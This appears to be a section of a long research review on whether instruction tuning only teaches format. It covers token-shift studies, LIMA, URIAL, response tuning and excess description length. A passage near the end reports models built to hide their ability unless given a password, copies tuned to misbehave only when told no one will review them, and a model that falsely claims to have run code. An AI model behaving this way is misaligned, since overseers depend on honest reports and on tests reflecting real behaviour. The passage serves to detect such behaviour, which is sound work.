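If tuning acts through a few decisive tokens, we should be able to find them. In *The Unlocking Spell on Base LLMs*, Lin, Ravichander and colleagues (2023) had a tuned model answer a request by greedy decoding. At each position in the answer, they gave the base model the same request and the answer so far, then checked where it ranked the tuned model's next token. They call a position unshifted if that token ranked first, marginal if second or third, and shifted if lower.

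Lin and colleagues used 1,000 requests to compare Llama-2-7B with its chat version, which had gone through both supervised fine-tuning and RLHF. The two models had the same first choice of token at 77.7% of positions. The chat model's token was among the base model's top three at 92.2% of positions and outside them at the other 7.8%. The researchers also examined two models that had received only supervised fine-tuning, Vicuna (built on Llama-2) and Mistral-Instruct. They put the share of tokens outside the base model's top three at 5% to 7% for all three pairs, slightly below the 7.8% average for Llama-2.

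Many of the shifted tokens were typical of an assistant's style, such as "Thank", "Here", "However", and the beginning of "Remember". Others were part of refusals and warnings, such as "sorry" and "cannot". The facts were mostly at unshifted positions. In one example the answer was "Chihuahua", and the base model's first choices included the name and the dog's weight and length. The model could write the answer fluently after the opening "Thank you for asking! The".

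The differences were largest at the start of a reply. Soon after the fifth token, the token the tuned model chose ranked, on average, among the base model's five most likely, and the probability the base model gave it kept rising through the reply. Lin and colleagues concluded that tuning mainly teaches a style, and they then got good answers from base models by putting three worked examples in the prompt.

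### Repetitions on later models

*Nudging* (2024) repeats the comparison on larger models, including Llama-2-70B and Gemma-2-27B. Uncertainty in the base model was a good predictor of where the base and tuned models disagreed. *What makes Reasoning Models Different?* (2025) applies the method to Qwen2.5 models with 1.5 billion weights. The mismatch between base and instruction-tuned models gradually shrank as the context grew, which matches the pattern Lin and colleagues found.

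*Sparse but Critical* (2026), by the Qwen Pilot Team at Alibaba, examines a different kind of post-training, reinforcement learning on problems whose answers a program can check. It compares the base model Qwen2.5-32B with two versions trained in this way, using the Jensen–Shannon divergence, a relative of the KL divergence that treats both distributions alike and runs from zero to one bit. On solutions to competition mathematics problems, the divergence was close to zero at more than 83% of token positions for the version trained with DAPO, and at more than 98% for the one trained with the more restrictive SimpleRL method. It was highest near the start of a solution and rose a little again at the end. Even where the models clearly diverged, the trained model's most likely token was among the base model's top three more than 80% of the time.

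Supervised fine-tuning of the same base model changed far more positions throughout the solution. *Does Math Reasoning Improve General LLM Capabilities?* (2025) and *The Imitation Game* (2026) also report larger shifts from supervised fine-tuning than from reinforcement learning. The low shares that Lin and colleagues found for chat models therefore don't hold for fine-tuning in general. A model that learns to imitate long solutions written by someone else may have to change many more of its choices.

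All these comparisons require the base model's probabilities, so researchers have run them on models with open weights. None of the models compared here has more than 70 billion parameters.

### Whether few changed tokens mean a shallow change

In the comparison by Lin and colleagues, the base model predicts each token from the text the tuned model has already written, which seriously weakens their conclusion. By the two-hundredth token, the base model has 199 tokens of a good answer to continue from, and matching the tuned model's next token is much easier than producing the answer from the beginning. Agreement at that point shows that the base model can continue the answer, but not that it would have produced the answer on its own. The increasing amount of tuned-model text could also explain part of why the two models disagree less later in a reply.

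Small rates of disagreement also add up. If two models disagreed on 1% of tokens, independently at each position, they would have less than a 1% chance of agreeing on all 500 tokens of a reply. *Reasoning Can Be Restored by Correcting a Few Decision Tokens* (2026) instead measures disagreement along the base model's own text, where its early mistakes remain in the context.

Another method is to have two models write one text together. The Alibaba team generated solutions with the base model but took the next token from the trained model wherever the two models' predictions diverged strongly. They tested this on the 2024 problems of AIME, an American mathematics competition. With SimpleRL as the trained model, replacing about 38 tokens per solution (less than 4%) raised accuracy from 8% to over 25%, which matched SimpleRL's own level. When SimpleRL wrote the solution and the base model supplied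 about 29 tokens, accuracy fell from 25.5% to the base model's level. With the stronger DAPO model, raising accuracy from 8% to over 44% took about 280 replacements per solution. Many of the base model's tokens looked reasonable, and a reader might have thought them interchangeable with the trained model's.

Zhang, Lu and colleagues (2026) ran a similar experiment in *What RL Brings to Reasoning*, using Qwen3-4B on 120 AIME problems. Reinforcement learning had raised accuracy from 10.0% to 19.3%. They let the base model write the solutions but used the trained model's first choice wherever the two models' first choices differed, which was at about 4% of positions. This raised the base model's accuracy to 18.4%, recovering about 90% of the gain. The average solution grew from 3,248 tokens, when the base model worked alone, to 6,217.

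The trained model usually began with "Alright". When Zhang and colleagues forced the base model to start with this word and gave it no other help, its accuracy rose to 13.2%. This rise was about a third of the full gain, most of which came from later tokens. The size of the effect is uncertain because the base model's score varied by about two points from run to run.

Those later tokens were mostly matters of content rather than style. In successful solutions to problems the base model had always failed alone, about 75% of the replacements that changed the text were ordinary content words, and only about 2% were opening or pause words such as "Alright" and "Wait". Inserting "Wait" by a fixed rule reduced accuracy to 4.5%, even though the trained model used the word often. The word evidently helped only in the right places, and choosing them may be the difficult part.

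The whole difficulty of a task can also lie in choosing a single token. If someone asks whether a program has a security flaw, the correctness of a long, well-organised reply may depend entirely on whether it starts with "Yes" or "No". Lin and colleagues count "sorry" and "cannot" among the stylistic tokens, but these words can determine whether a person gets any help.

Counting changed first choices can also miss changes. *LightReasoner* (2025) compares a stronger model with a weaker one and finds that their probabilities differed substantially at 10% of the positions where both had the same first choice. Such differences could affect the output when a model samples at random. The positions where models disagree most aren't necessarily the important ones. In *Simple LLM Baselines are Competitive for Model Diffing* (2026), a search for such positions found mostly minor differences, such as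 whether a model used a heading or a particular notation for formulas.

Two models can favour the same next token at most positions and still differ greatly in ability. *R2R* (Fu, Ge and colleagues, 2025) compared reasoning models of 1.5 billion and 32 billion weights from DeepSeek's R1 family. On text written by the large model, the two models' most likely next tokens differed at only 11% of positions overall and 7% in mathematics. Many of these differences were harmless, such as "let us" for "let's". Yet the large model's accuracy on AIME was 4.8 times the small model's. Measured by how often their most likely tokens differed, the two models were closer to each other than Llama-2 was to its chat version, although the tasks differed and the two reasoning models probably shared a style of writing.

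Fu and colleagues also mixed the two models. When they used the large model for about 13% of the tokens and the small one for the rest, accuracy rose to 4.6 times what the small model achieved alone. The large model has over twenty times as many weights, so this improvement doesn't show that the small model already had the missing ability. Similarly, if a base model improves when some tokens come from a tuned version of it, that doesn't show the base model already had the ability.

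## How few examples are enough, and the superficial alignment hypothesis

If a base model already has most of an assistant's abilities, a very small tuning set should be enough to bring them out. Researchers at Meta and three universities tried this with exactly 1,000 examples. Their paper, *LIMA* (Zhou, Liu and colleagues, 2023), gave the idea a name, the superficial alignment hypothesis. ("Alignment" here means the training that turns a base model into an assistant.)

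The superficial alignment hypothesis is that a model's "knowledge and capabilities are learnt almost entirely during pretraining", and that alignment teaches it "which subdistribution of formats should be used when interacting with users". A base model can write exam papers, forum threads and encyclopedia entries. On this view, tuning teaches it to write helpful answers instead.

The superficial alignment hypothesis holds that a model's abilities come from pretraining and that tuning teaches it a format. Zhou and colleagues infer that a rather small set of examples is enough to tune a model. This doesn't necessarily follow, because an ability from pretraining could take many thousands of examples to bring out. A small dataset could also teach something new. The success of a small dataset is therefore only indirect evidence about where the model's abilities came from.

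### LIMA's thousand examples

Zhou and colleagues wanted varied prompts, with responses that all sounded like the same helpful assistant. They took most of their examples from websites and wrote 200 themselves:

| Source | Examples | Average response (tokens) |
|---|---|---|
| Stack Exchange, science and technology | 200 | 523 |
| Stack Exchange, other subjects | 200 | 530 |
| wikiHow | 200 | 1,811 |
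| Stories from Reddit | 150 | 274 |
| An academic collection of language tasks | 50 | 92 |
| The researchers | 200 | 334 |

The Stack Exchange examples pair highly rated questions with their top answers, excluding answers that were very short or very long, used the first person, or referred to other answers.

LIMA used far fewer examples than InstructGPT, 1,000 compared with 12,725 demonstrations, but no less text, because its responses are much longer. They came to roughly 685,000 tokens before the researchers trimmed the longest, compared with about 550,000 for InstructGPT. More than half of LIMA's text came from wikiHow.

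The researchers tuned the 65-billion-weight version of LLaMA, Meta's base model. They picked the final model by hand from versions saved between the fifth and tenth passes through the data because, as with InstructGPT, the model's answers got better even as its predictions of held-out text got worse.

Crowd workers then compared LIMA's answers to 300 prompts with those of other models available in April 2023. They judged LIMA's answer equal or better in 43% of comparisons with GPT-4, 46% with Claude, 58% with Google's Bard and 65% with DaVinci003, an OpenAI model trained with RLHF. These figures count every tie in LIMA's favour, so a model exactly as good as LIMA would produce a figure above 50%.

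These rivals also had different base models. Alpaca 65B is a fairer comparison, because it started from the same LLaMA model and was trained on 52,000 machine-written examples. People still tended to prefer LIMA. A thousand carefully chosen examples can evidently work better than 52,000 less carefully chosen ones, but we can't tell from this how well 52,000 carefully chosen ones would have worked.

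Zhou and colleagues also graded 50 of LIMA's answers themselves. They rated half excellent and found that six failed to do what the prompt asked. Results were similar on 20 prompts unlike anything in the training data, with nine excellent answers and four failures. But the test may have been easier than real use. Some of the researchers wrote training prompts and others wrote most of the test prompts, and they acknowledge that contact between the two groups gave the prompts something in common.

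LIMA was less reliable at refusing harmful requests. Its training data contained 13 harmful or questionable requests with full or partial refusals. It responded safely to 24 of 30 sensitive test prompts, but to only six of the ten with malicious intent. When a user asked what to slip into the food of a neighbour's barking dog, LIMA recommended an antihistamine.

### Quality, diversity and quantity

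Zhou and colleagues tested which properties of the data mattered by tuning a LLaMA model with 7 billion weights on several datasets. ChatGPT graded the answers for helpfulness from 1 to 6. Using 2,000 Stack Exchange examples without quality filters, instead of filtered ones, lowered the average grade by half a point. Stack Exchange questions cover a wide range, while every wikiHow prompt asks how to do something, and the filtered Stack Exchange data gave significantly better results than wikiHow. The researchers attribute this to diversity but acknowledge that the two sites differ in other ways.

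The researchers increased the number of filtered Stack Exchange examples up to sixteenfold, with no clear change in the grades ChatGPT gave the model's answers. This is the paper's most direct evidence that a small dataset is enough, but the grades might not have shown a gain in accuracy that didn't also make the answers look more helpful.

The original 1,000 examples included no multi-turn conversations. In ten test conversations, LIMA could refer back to earlier turns, but in six it failed to follow the prompt within three exchanges. The researchers then tuned the base model again with 30 dialogues added to the data. The share of excellent replies rose from 45.2% to 76.1%, and failures fell from 15 in 42 replies to 1 in 46. Ten conversations are a small sample, but 30 dialogues could hardly teach a model to converse from nothing, so much of this ability must have come from pretraining.

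### Prompts instead of tuning

Lin and colleagues cut the number of examples to three and did not change the model's weights. Their 1,011-token prompt, URIAL (untuned LLMs with restyled in-context alignment), describes a helpful and harmless assistant and then gives three requests with answers. The answers share a style, with an engaging opening, a list where appropriate and a closing summary. One request is for the best way to torture a friend who stole money, and its answer explains the ethical problem and offers constructive advice instead.

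GPT-4 and ChatGPT graded answers to 1,000 prompts from 1 to 5 on qualities such as helpfulness, factuality and safety. Llama-2-7B averaged 2.90 with only a simple template around the request, 3.18 with ordinary worked examples and 4.33 with URIAL. Its RLHF-trained chat version scored 4.47. The difference between ordinary examples and URIAL suggests that style mattered a great deal, although URIAL also added the description of the assistant. With stronger base models, URIAL beat the developers' tuned versions, by 4.63 to 4.44 for Mistral-7B and 4.74 to 4.67 for Llama-2-70B. Lin and colleagues think that tuning may still be necessary for coding, mathematics and interactive agents.

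Zhao, Andriushchenko and colleagues (2024), in *Is In-Context Learning Sufficient for Instruction Following in LLMs?*, tried URIAL on more base models. They used MT-Bench, a test in which GPT-4 grades the answer to a question and then the answer to a follow-up, each out of 10. Four of their comparisons were:

| Base model | First answer: URIAL | First answer: tuned version | Follow-up: URIAL | Follow-up: tuned version |
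|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B-v0.1 | 7.49 | 7.31 | 5.86 | 6.39 |
| Llama-2-70B | 7.61 | 7.37 | 6.61 | 7.03 |
| Llama-3-70B | 7.71 | 8.96 | 5.09 | 8.51 |
| GPT-4 | 7.96 | 8.96 | 5.04 | 9.03 |

URIAL scored higher than the tuned versions on first answers only for Mistral-7B-v0.1 and Llama-2-70B, both of which Lin and colleagues had used. It scored lower on follow-up questions in every case, partly because its examples have only one turn. When Zhao and colleagues extended the examples to two turns, Llama-3.1-8B's follow-up score rose from 5.31 to 6.44, still below the tuned version's 7.73.

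URIAL's success also came partly from Lin and colleagues' use of greedy decoding with a repetition penalty. With the same settings and no examples, the base model Mistral-7B-v0.2 scored 6.61 on first answers, compared with 7.00 with URIAL. Random sampling and repetition may therefore account for some of a base model's apparent inability to answer.

Adding good examples to the prompt raised first-answer scores until they levelled off at 10 to 30 examples. Zhao and colleagues also tuned models on examples from the same dataset. For Mistral-7B-v0.2, prompting and tuning scored almost the same on first answers with up to 50 examples, and tuning continued to improve with more. For Llama-3.1-8B, prompting did better with 3 to 30 examples, and tuning needed 2,000 or more to catch up. Tuning was better for both models on follow-up questions, even though the examples for both methods had only one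 turn.

URIAL's shortfall undermines the idea that three examples in a prompt can replace tuning. It doesn't refute the superficial alignment hypothesis, because prompting may bring out a model's abilities less effectively than changing its weights.

In another test, Zhao and colleagues removed the questions from URIAL's examples and left only the answers. Mistral-7B-v0.2's first-answer score barely changed, from 6.99 to 6.94. When they kept the questions and removed the answers, the score fell to 5.90, below the 6.52 it scored without any examples. The prompt evidently worked mainly by showing what answers look like.

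### Tuning on responses alone

Hewitt and colleagues found that the same is largely true of tuning. They took the 1,030 LIMA examples, including the dialogues, and replaced every instruction with an empty string, a method they call response tuning. Instruction tuning raises $p(y \mid x)$, the probability of a response $y$ given its instruction $x$, while response tuning raises only $p(y)$, so it can't directly teach the model which response goes with which instruction.

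They then gave the response-tuned models ordinary instructions. Response-tuned Llama-2-7B won 43.3% of comparisons against its instruction-tuned version, up from 2.4% for the untuned base model. For OLMo-7B, the win rate rose from 4.7% to 43.7%.

Just under 10% of LIMA's responses begin by rephrasing the instruction, which could have given the models a hint. When the researchers removed most of this rephrasing, OLMo's win rate was still 43.3%. The words "user" and "assistant" in the formatting didn't explain the result either, since Llama's win rate was 41.8% when the researchers replaced them with the letters A and B.

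The explanation Hewitt and colleagues propose is that a base model already connects instructions with suitable responses, but gives all such responses a low probability. To test this, they paired each instruction with its own response and with the response to a random other instruction, and checked how often

$$p_\theta(\text{response} \mid \text{instruction}) > p_\theta(\text{response}' \mid \text{instruction})$$

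where response′ is the one that belongs to the other instruction. This held for 80.4% of pairs with base Llama-2-7B and 77.4% with the instruction-tuned version. For OLMo it was 74.5% and 74.3%. Guessing would give 50%. The test is crude, because a long response usually has a lower probability than a short one whether or not it is right, but this affects base and tuned models alike.

An invented example shows how response tuning could work. Suppose that, after a request for a tiramisu recipe, a base model gives a total probability of 0.96 to further requests, 0.036 to tiramisu recipes and 0.004 to answers to other questions. Tuning then makes any text that reads like an answer 1,000 times more likely relative to all other text, whatever the request. The proportions become 0.96 to 36 to 4, so the model writes a tiramisu recipe about 88% of the time, even though tuning has taught it nothing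 about tiramisu or about which answers suit which requests.

An, Kim and Kim (2024), in *Revealing the Inherent Instructability of Pre-Trained Language Models*, tested the same idea with four base models and the responses from three datasets. Human raters found 90% of the answers from response-tuned Gemma-2-9B acceptable, and 84% of those from the smaller Gemma-2-2B. Training on instructions as well helped more when requests were detailed. On InFoBench, which splits each request into separate requirements, Llama-3.1-8B met 77% of the requirements after instruction tuning and 69% after response tuning. One prompt asked for exam questions followed by keywords in brackets, separated by semicolons, but the response-tuned model put the keywords before the questions and used commas.

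An and colleagues also added refusals to the training responses, but left out the harmful requests they answered. The tuned models then refused harmful requests much more often. Their refusal rates approached those of models trained on the requests too, though they needed more examples to reach those rates. The base models must already have been able to recognise many harmful requests, although the refusals also explained the policy for refusing, which probably helped.

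This tuning did not make the models more capable in general. Base Llama-3.1-8B averaged 59.87% on six tests of knowledge and reasoning. The average fell to 56.24% with instruction tuning on Alpaca's 52,000 examples, and to 54.05% with response tuning instead.

### Tuning on a single task

Response tuning still shows the model good answers to many kinds of request. To test whether even this was necessary, Hewitt and colleagues next tuned models on one narrow task at a time, so that the training responses would be bad answers to most requests. They then compared these models with a LIMA-tuned model on general requests.

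| Training task | Examples | Llama-2-7B win rate | OLMo-7B win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (base model) | 0 | 2.4% | 4.7% |
| Short Python programs | 374 | 16.9% | 10.4% |
| School mathematics problems | 1,000 | 23.7% | 30.3% |
| Poems from their titles | 571 | 22.9% | 21.9% |
| Recipes from the names of dishes | 1,000 | 14.6% | 21.5% |
| Chess games from the players' ratings | 1,000 | 2.1% | 6.3% |

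A model tuned only on poems answered in prose when asked how US states got their names. The tuned models still showed traces of their training data. The recipe-tuned model began its answer with a hyphen, as the ingredient lists in its training recipes did. The mathematics-tuned model ended most answers with four hash signs and a whole number, the format its training solutions used for the result. Otherwise, it followed the style of those solutions only when the request resembled a mathematics problem.

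These models lost most of their comparisons, so a single task can't replace varied data. But the researchers found that win rates above 10% generally meant the responses were reasonable, and every task except chess reached that level with both models.

After training on chess, the models answered almost every prompt with a chess game. Hewitt and colleagues suspect this is partly because games open in few ways, which makes the first tokens very predictable. That would fit with how strongly the first tokens influence the rest of a reply. Another possible reason is that the chess prompts contained only player ratings, while the other prompts read more like requests.

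### Three handwritten rules

If so many kinds of training produce instruction following, the necessary change to a base model's probabilities may be simple. The base and tuned models agree on most tokens, but that doesn't prove the change is simple. Hewitt and colleagues point out that a weak chess engine might choose the same move as a strong one 95% of the time, and the other 5% could still be very hard to find. So they tried to write the change by hand.

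They gave every token a score according to three rules, turned the scores into probabilities $p_{\mathrm{rules}}$, and multiplied these by the base model's:

$$p_a(w \mid x) = \frac{p_{\mathrm{base}}(w \mid x)\, p_{\mathrm{rules}}(w \mid x)}{Z(x)}$$

Here $w$ is a possible next token, $x$ is the text so far, $p_a$ is the adapted model's probability and $Z(x)$ makes the probabilities add up to one. One rule makes the response more likely to end as it gets longer. Another makes tokens less likely if they have already appeared in the response. The third changes the probabilities of 15 words or symbols by fixed amounts throughout the response. For example, it lowers the probability of the angle bracket used in the formatting, and of "I", "We" and "should", which base models often used to begin needless refusals.

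With these rules and no training, Llama-2-7B won 24.4% of comparisons with the LIMA-tuned version, about as many as it won after the best single-task training. Removing any one of the rules lowered the win rate, to 10.4% without the rule on ending, 14.3% without the rule on repetition and 16.3% without the changes to the 15 words.

None of the rules depends on what the user asked, so the relevance of the answers must come from the base model. This is some of the most direct evidence that base models can already follow instructions. It only partly supports the hypothesis, because the adapted model still lost about three-quarters of its comparisons. The researchers also adjusted the rules by hand on a separate set of prompts, and they call only one of the paper's three sample answers really good.

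### When the format is most of what a model learns

In these experiments, learning the format of an answer seems to let a model use an ability it already has. A model can also learn the format without having much ability. Kung and Peng (2023), in *Do Models Really Learn to Follow Instructions?*, tuned a T5 model with 770 million weights on hundreds of language tasks and tested it on 119 others.

Each task came with a written definition. For classification tasks, Kung and Peng reduced the definition to a list of the permitted labels, and for tasks that required written text, they removed it. Models trained and tested this way scored almost as well as models that had the full definitions. Training with incorrect worked examples was also nearly as good as training with correct ones when there were at most 50 training items per task.

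After tuning on one item per task, the share of classification answers that used a permitted label rose from 27% to 97%. Accuracy rose from 12.78% to 43%, about the same as the 42.6% expected from choosing a permitted label at random, which suggests that the model had mainly learned the answer format. With 200 items per task, accuracy reached 52%, so the model eventually learned more than the format.

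A large improvement on new tasks therefore does not by itself show that tuning has drawn out an ability to do them. Kung and Peng studied small models, and the result may not apply to every kind of tuning. Alpaca, which was trained on more open-ended requests, did use definitions. When Kung and Peng removed them, its score on tasks that required written text fell from 44.40 to 34.80.

### Performance that keeps rising with more data

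Raghavendra, Nath and Hendryx (2024), in *Revisiting the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis*, object that LIMA and URIAL relied on subjective judgements of chat answers. They tuned Llama-2, Llama-3 and Mistral models on between 100 and 10,000 examples and tested them on mathematics, coding, instruction following and questions that need several steps of reasoning. Performance kept rising with more data, roughly according to a power law:

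$$P \propto D^{1/b}$$

where $P$ is the score, $D$ is the number of examples and $b$ is a constant fitted to the results. If $b$ were 10, for instance, ten times as many examples would multiply the score by about 1.26. The law can't hold indefinitely, since accuracy can't exceed 100%, but there was no sign of a plateau at a thousand examples.

They also tuned Llama-3-8B on 1,000 LIMA examples and, separately, on 1,000 GSM8K school mathematics problems. The LIMA-tuned model solved 14.7% of the test problems and the mathematics-tuned one 46.5%. Yet when GPT-4o judged their answers to the same problems, it preferred the LIMA-tuned model in 84.4% of comparisons and the mathematics-tuned one in 0.24%. This is a serious problem for much of the evidence above, because human and machine preferences may miss large differences in correctness.

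The rising scores are weaker evidence that tuning taught the models to reason. An and colleagues report that untuned Llama-3.1-8B solved 55.72% of GSM8K problems with eight worked examples in its prompt. That model is slightly newer than the base model Raghavendra and colleagues used, and the test setup differed, so the comparison is rough. But it suggests that their base model could already do much of this mathematics, and that general chat examples were a poor way to elicit that ability.

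Raghavendra and colleagues had GPT-4o sort the models' mistakes by type. Formatting errors largely stopped falling after 100 examples, while reasoning errors continued to fall. The total number of mistakes also tracked reasoning errors more closely than formatting errors ($r^2$ of 0.98 against 0.93 for mathematics). This closer correlation adds little, because once a model has learned the format, most of its remaining mistakes are bound to involve reasoning or arithmetic. The researchers acknowledge that the models may have learned to apply their reasoning more effectively, which is compatible with having acquired it in pretraining.

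*Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity* (Vergara-Browne, Patil and colleagues, 2026) attributes a similar objection to Lambert (2025). Lambert's argument is that if a model already had the knowledge and capabilities for a task, its performance should level off after very little tuning, and on many tasks it doesn't. This assumes that existing abilities are easy to bring out, which may not be true when a task needs the model to use many of them together and reliably.

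### What the last layer can reproduce

Chen, Perin and colleagues (2025), in *Extracting and Understanding the Superficial Knowledge in Alignment*, tried to measure how much of alignment is superficial. The last step in a language model multiplies its internal summary of the text by a matrix to produce a score for each possible next token. Chen and colleagues kept the rest of a base model fixed and trained only a correction to this matrix, so that the output would match the chat version's as closely as possible. They use "superficial" for whatever this correction can capture, because the correction changes how the model chooses tokens without changing how it processes the preceding text.

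| Llama-2 model | Problems solved (GSM8K) | Truthful and informative answers | Harmful answers to dangerous requests |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7B, base | 3.7% | 34% | 66% |
| 7B, base with new last layer | 14.0% | 66% | 0% |
| 7B, chat | 23.0% | 68% | 0% |
| 13B, base | 6.6% | 23% | 80% |
| 13B, base with new last layer | 22.6% | 55% | 0% |
| 13B, chat | 32.4% | 71% | 0% |

The new last layer reproduced all the improvement in safety on this test. The researchers calculated that it reproduced an average of 58% of the improvement in mathematics and 78% of the improvement in truthfulness. They attribute the rest to reasoning and the use of context. In one example, the base model with the new layer set out the steps of a calculation properly but added $204, $160 and $330 to get $894. The chat model got the correct total, $694.

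The results show that Llama-2's post-training changed more than its choice of words at the last step. The other changes may not have added new ability, though, because a change deeper in the network could also make a model use something it had already learned. A change to the last layer could also be large. In Llama-2-7B, that layer's matrix has about 131 million entries, enough to store much more than a style.

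### Instructions in the pretraining data

A base model may be able to follow instructions because it has already read many instructions paired with responses. An and colleagues suggest that it could learn this from question-and-answer threads on Stack Exchange, a common source of pretraining data. LIMA took 400 of its examples from the same site, so the base model may have seen some of them before. Instruction data that developers deliberately add to pretraining can't be the whole explanation, since OLMo gave similar results without it. Forum threads could still explain much of the ability.

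This is consistent with the claim that ability comes from pretraining, but it makes the small size of the tuning set less informative. If a model has practised on many thousands of questions and answers before tuning begins, the success of tuning on another thousand doesn't tell us how many it needed in total. And if developers move instruction data from post-training to pretraining, the hypothesis becomes easier to confirm without any change in how models learn.

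### Whether the claim needs a stated level of performance

Vergara-Browne and colleagues respond to the critics by arguing that the hypothesis has never been precisely defined, because terms such as "knowledge" and "capabilities" are too vague. They propose defining it with two numbers, a score $\delta$ on a task and a program length $b$ in bits. A model is adaptable to the task at that level if some program of at most $b$ bits, with access to the model's weights, reaches a score of $\delta$. The hypothesis is then that, for many tasks that would need a very long program without the model, a relatively small $b$ is enough for a relatively high $\delta$. A score that keeps rising with more data doesn't contradict this, because a higher score may take more bits.

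Zhou and colleagues claimed that a small dataset could tune a model sufficiently, while Raghavendra and colleagues tested whether it could bring performance to its maximum. This difference explains part of the dispute. A thousand examples can be enough for a model to give answers that people often like, but far too few for it to do mathematics reliably.

But the reply also makes the hypothesis harder to refute. Vergara-Browne and colleagues acknowledge that there is no principled way to choose $b$ and $\delta$, so a defender can answer almost any bad result by accepting a lower score or a longer program. A short program shows that tuning needed to add little information, but not that it taught only a format, because the missing part of a skill can be short too. For example, a formula of a few hundred bits could let a model solve a class of problems that it could not solve before.

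## What a latent capability is, and how many bits it takes to draw it out

A latent capability is an ability that a model's weights already support but its default behaviour doesn't show. Elicitation means getting the model to show such an ability, and teaching means adding one that the weights didn't support before. These definitions don't specify what "support" means. Weights might count as supporting an ability if some prompt brings it out, if changing a few of the weights does, or if the necessary change could be described in very few bits.

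### Finding an ability with a prompt

A base model that answers questions properly after reading three worked examples probably already had the ability. When none of the prompts tried works, it is harder to tell whether the model has the ability, because nobody can try every prompt. *The Elicitation Game* (2025) reports that people have drawn latent abilities out of models, sometimes long after release.

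Researchers can also build models that look less capable than they are when tested with ordinary prompts. *Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models* (2024) describes models that perform well only when the prompt contains a secret password. In one experiment, Deepseek 7B learned to imitate the poor code of a much smaller model, Pythia-1B, whenever the password was missing. Fine-tuning on a few good demonstrations then recovered most of its coding ability without the password.

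A successful prompt can also mislead, because it may supply knowledge the model didn't have. A long enough prompt could contain a whole textbook. If a prompt sets out the rules of a newly invented card game and the model then plays it correctly, the rules came from the prompt.

### Finding an ability by changing a few weights

Small changes to the weights can bring out behaviours that prompts miss. In *Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning*, Kane, Jiao and colleagues (2026) looked for behaviours that a model can produce but shows only in particular circumstances. They tuned copies of Qwen3-8B to misbehave only when the developer's instructions indicated that nobody would review the responses. Given such instructions, one copy failed to mention obvious dangers, for example, and another praised faulty reasoning. Each copy had a matching control that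 always behaved well.

The researchers tried ten attacks meant to make a model drop its good behaviour, and the attacks worked at indistinguishable rates on the models with a hidden bad behaviour and on their controls. They then trained both on 450 open examples of the bad behaviour, updating only a random 5% of the weights. After this training, for all five behaviours they had chosen, the model with the hidden behaviour showed more of it than its control.

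The two models differed only when the number of trained weights was in the right range, because neither learned the behaviour with too few and both learned it with too many. The method also worked on Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a model that nobody had tuned for the purpose and that sometimes claims to have run code when it hasn't. Training 5% of a LoRA adapter on examples of this produced 64% of the effect of training the whole adapter. The figure was zero for angry outbursts and for recommending hard drugs, which a large search over prompts had failed to find in the model. Kane and colleagues have not established how often the method raises false alarms or misses a behaviour, and the investigator needs examples of the behaviour they are looking for.

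### Why the change has to be counted in bits

The definition of a latent capability needs to limit the size of the weight change that produces the behaviour. Without a limit, every network would have nearly every capability latent in it. Even a network with random weights, which can't do anything useful, would have all the abilities of a trained model of the same design if someone replaced its weights with that model's.

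Counting the bits in a change is more reliable than counting the changed weights, because a single number with enough digits could store a book. It also works for prompts. Making a random network do a task by copying in 7 billion trained weights of 16 bits each takes 112 billion bits, or 14 gigabytes. If a few hundred bytes are enough to make a pretrained model do the same task, and the task is complicated, the pretrained weights must have supplied most of what it needs.

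### Excess description length

Donoway and colleagues count the bits that a model absorbs from its tuning data. They imagine two people, Alice and Bob, who have identical copies of a base model and have agreed on a training procedure. Alice has a set of questions and answers, while Bob has only the questions. Alice wants Bob to end up with the same tuned model she does.

She could send him the tuned weights, but that might take billions of bits. Instead, she sends the answers one at a time and uses the model to compress them. Each answer takes as many bits as the model's loss on it. After each answer, both of them train their copies on it, so the copies stay identical and the next answer usually costs less. The total cost is the prequential minimum description length ("prequential" is short for "predictive sequential"):

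$$\mathrm{MDL}=\sum_{i=1}^{n}\ell(\theta_{i-1};x_i,y_i)$$

Here $n$ is the number of examples, $x_i$ and $y_i$ are the $i$-th question and answer, $\theta_{i-1}$ are the model's weights just before it trains on that answer, and $\ell$ is the loss in bits. If Alice and Bob go through the data again, Alice sends nothing more, because Bob already has the answers.

Some of this cost has nothing to do with learning. Several wordings of an answer may be equally good, and even the final model can't know which one comes next. If the final model, with weights $\theta^*$, needs an average of $L_{\mathrm{test}}(\theta^*)$ bits for an answer it has never seen, then $n$ new answers would still cost $n$ times as much. Subtracting this gives the excess description length, or EDL:

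$$\mathrm{EDL}=\mathrm{MDL}-n\,L_{\mathrm{test}}(\theta^*)=\sum_{i=1}^{n}\big[\ell(\theta_{i-1};x_i,y_i)-L_{\mathrm{test}}(\theta^*)\big]$$

The sum on the right adds up how much worse each prediction during training was than the final model's average. On a graph of the loss, EDL is the area between the training curve and the model's final level.

Suppose a model trains on eight examples, with losses of 4 bits on the first, 1 bit on the second and 0.5 bits on each of the other six. Its final test loss is 0.5 bits per example. Sending the eight answers as the model trains takes $4+1+6\times0.5=8$ bits. Sending eight new answers with the final model would take $8\times0.5=4$ bits, so the EDL is $8-4=4$ bits.

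Now suppose a second model takes 1,000 examples to make the same progress, with its loss falling evenly from 4 bits to 0.5. Its average loss during training is 2.25 bits, so the answers take about 2,250 bits to encode. The final model would need 500 bits to encode as many new answers, which leaves an EDL of about 1,750 bits. Both models start at 4 bits and end at 0.5, so they would look the same in tests before and after training, even though the second absorbed over 400 times as much information. The natural interpretation is that the first model only needed to find out what the task was, while the second had to learn how to do it.

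EDL is zero when there is nothing to learn. If every answer is a random choice among four options, each takes 2 bits to encode both before and after training, so the EDL for 100 examples is $200-200=0$ bits. The model may memorise all 100 answers, but this doesn't help it predict new ones. EDL can fall below zero if training makes the model worse on new examples. In the experiments that accompany the theory, shuffling the labels brought EDL close to zero.

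EDL also depends on the training procedure. Suppose that, in the eight-example run, a lower learning rate (the size of each update) makes the loss fall by 0.5 bits per example, from 4 on the first to 0.5 on the last. Encoding the answers now takes 18 bits instead of 8. If further passes over the data bring the test loss to the same 0.5 bits, the EDL is 14 bits instead of 4, although the base model, the data and the final performance are the same. Donoway and colleagues regard this as a real difference in how efficiently procedures extract information, and they advise keeping the procedure fixed when comparing models. But it makes EDL harder to use as a measure of what the base model could already do, because a high EDL may mean only that the training was inefficient.

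### How a single example can be enough

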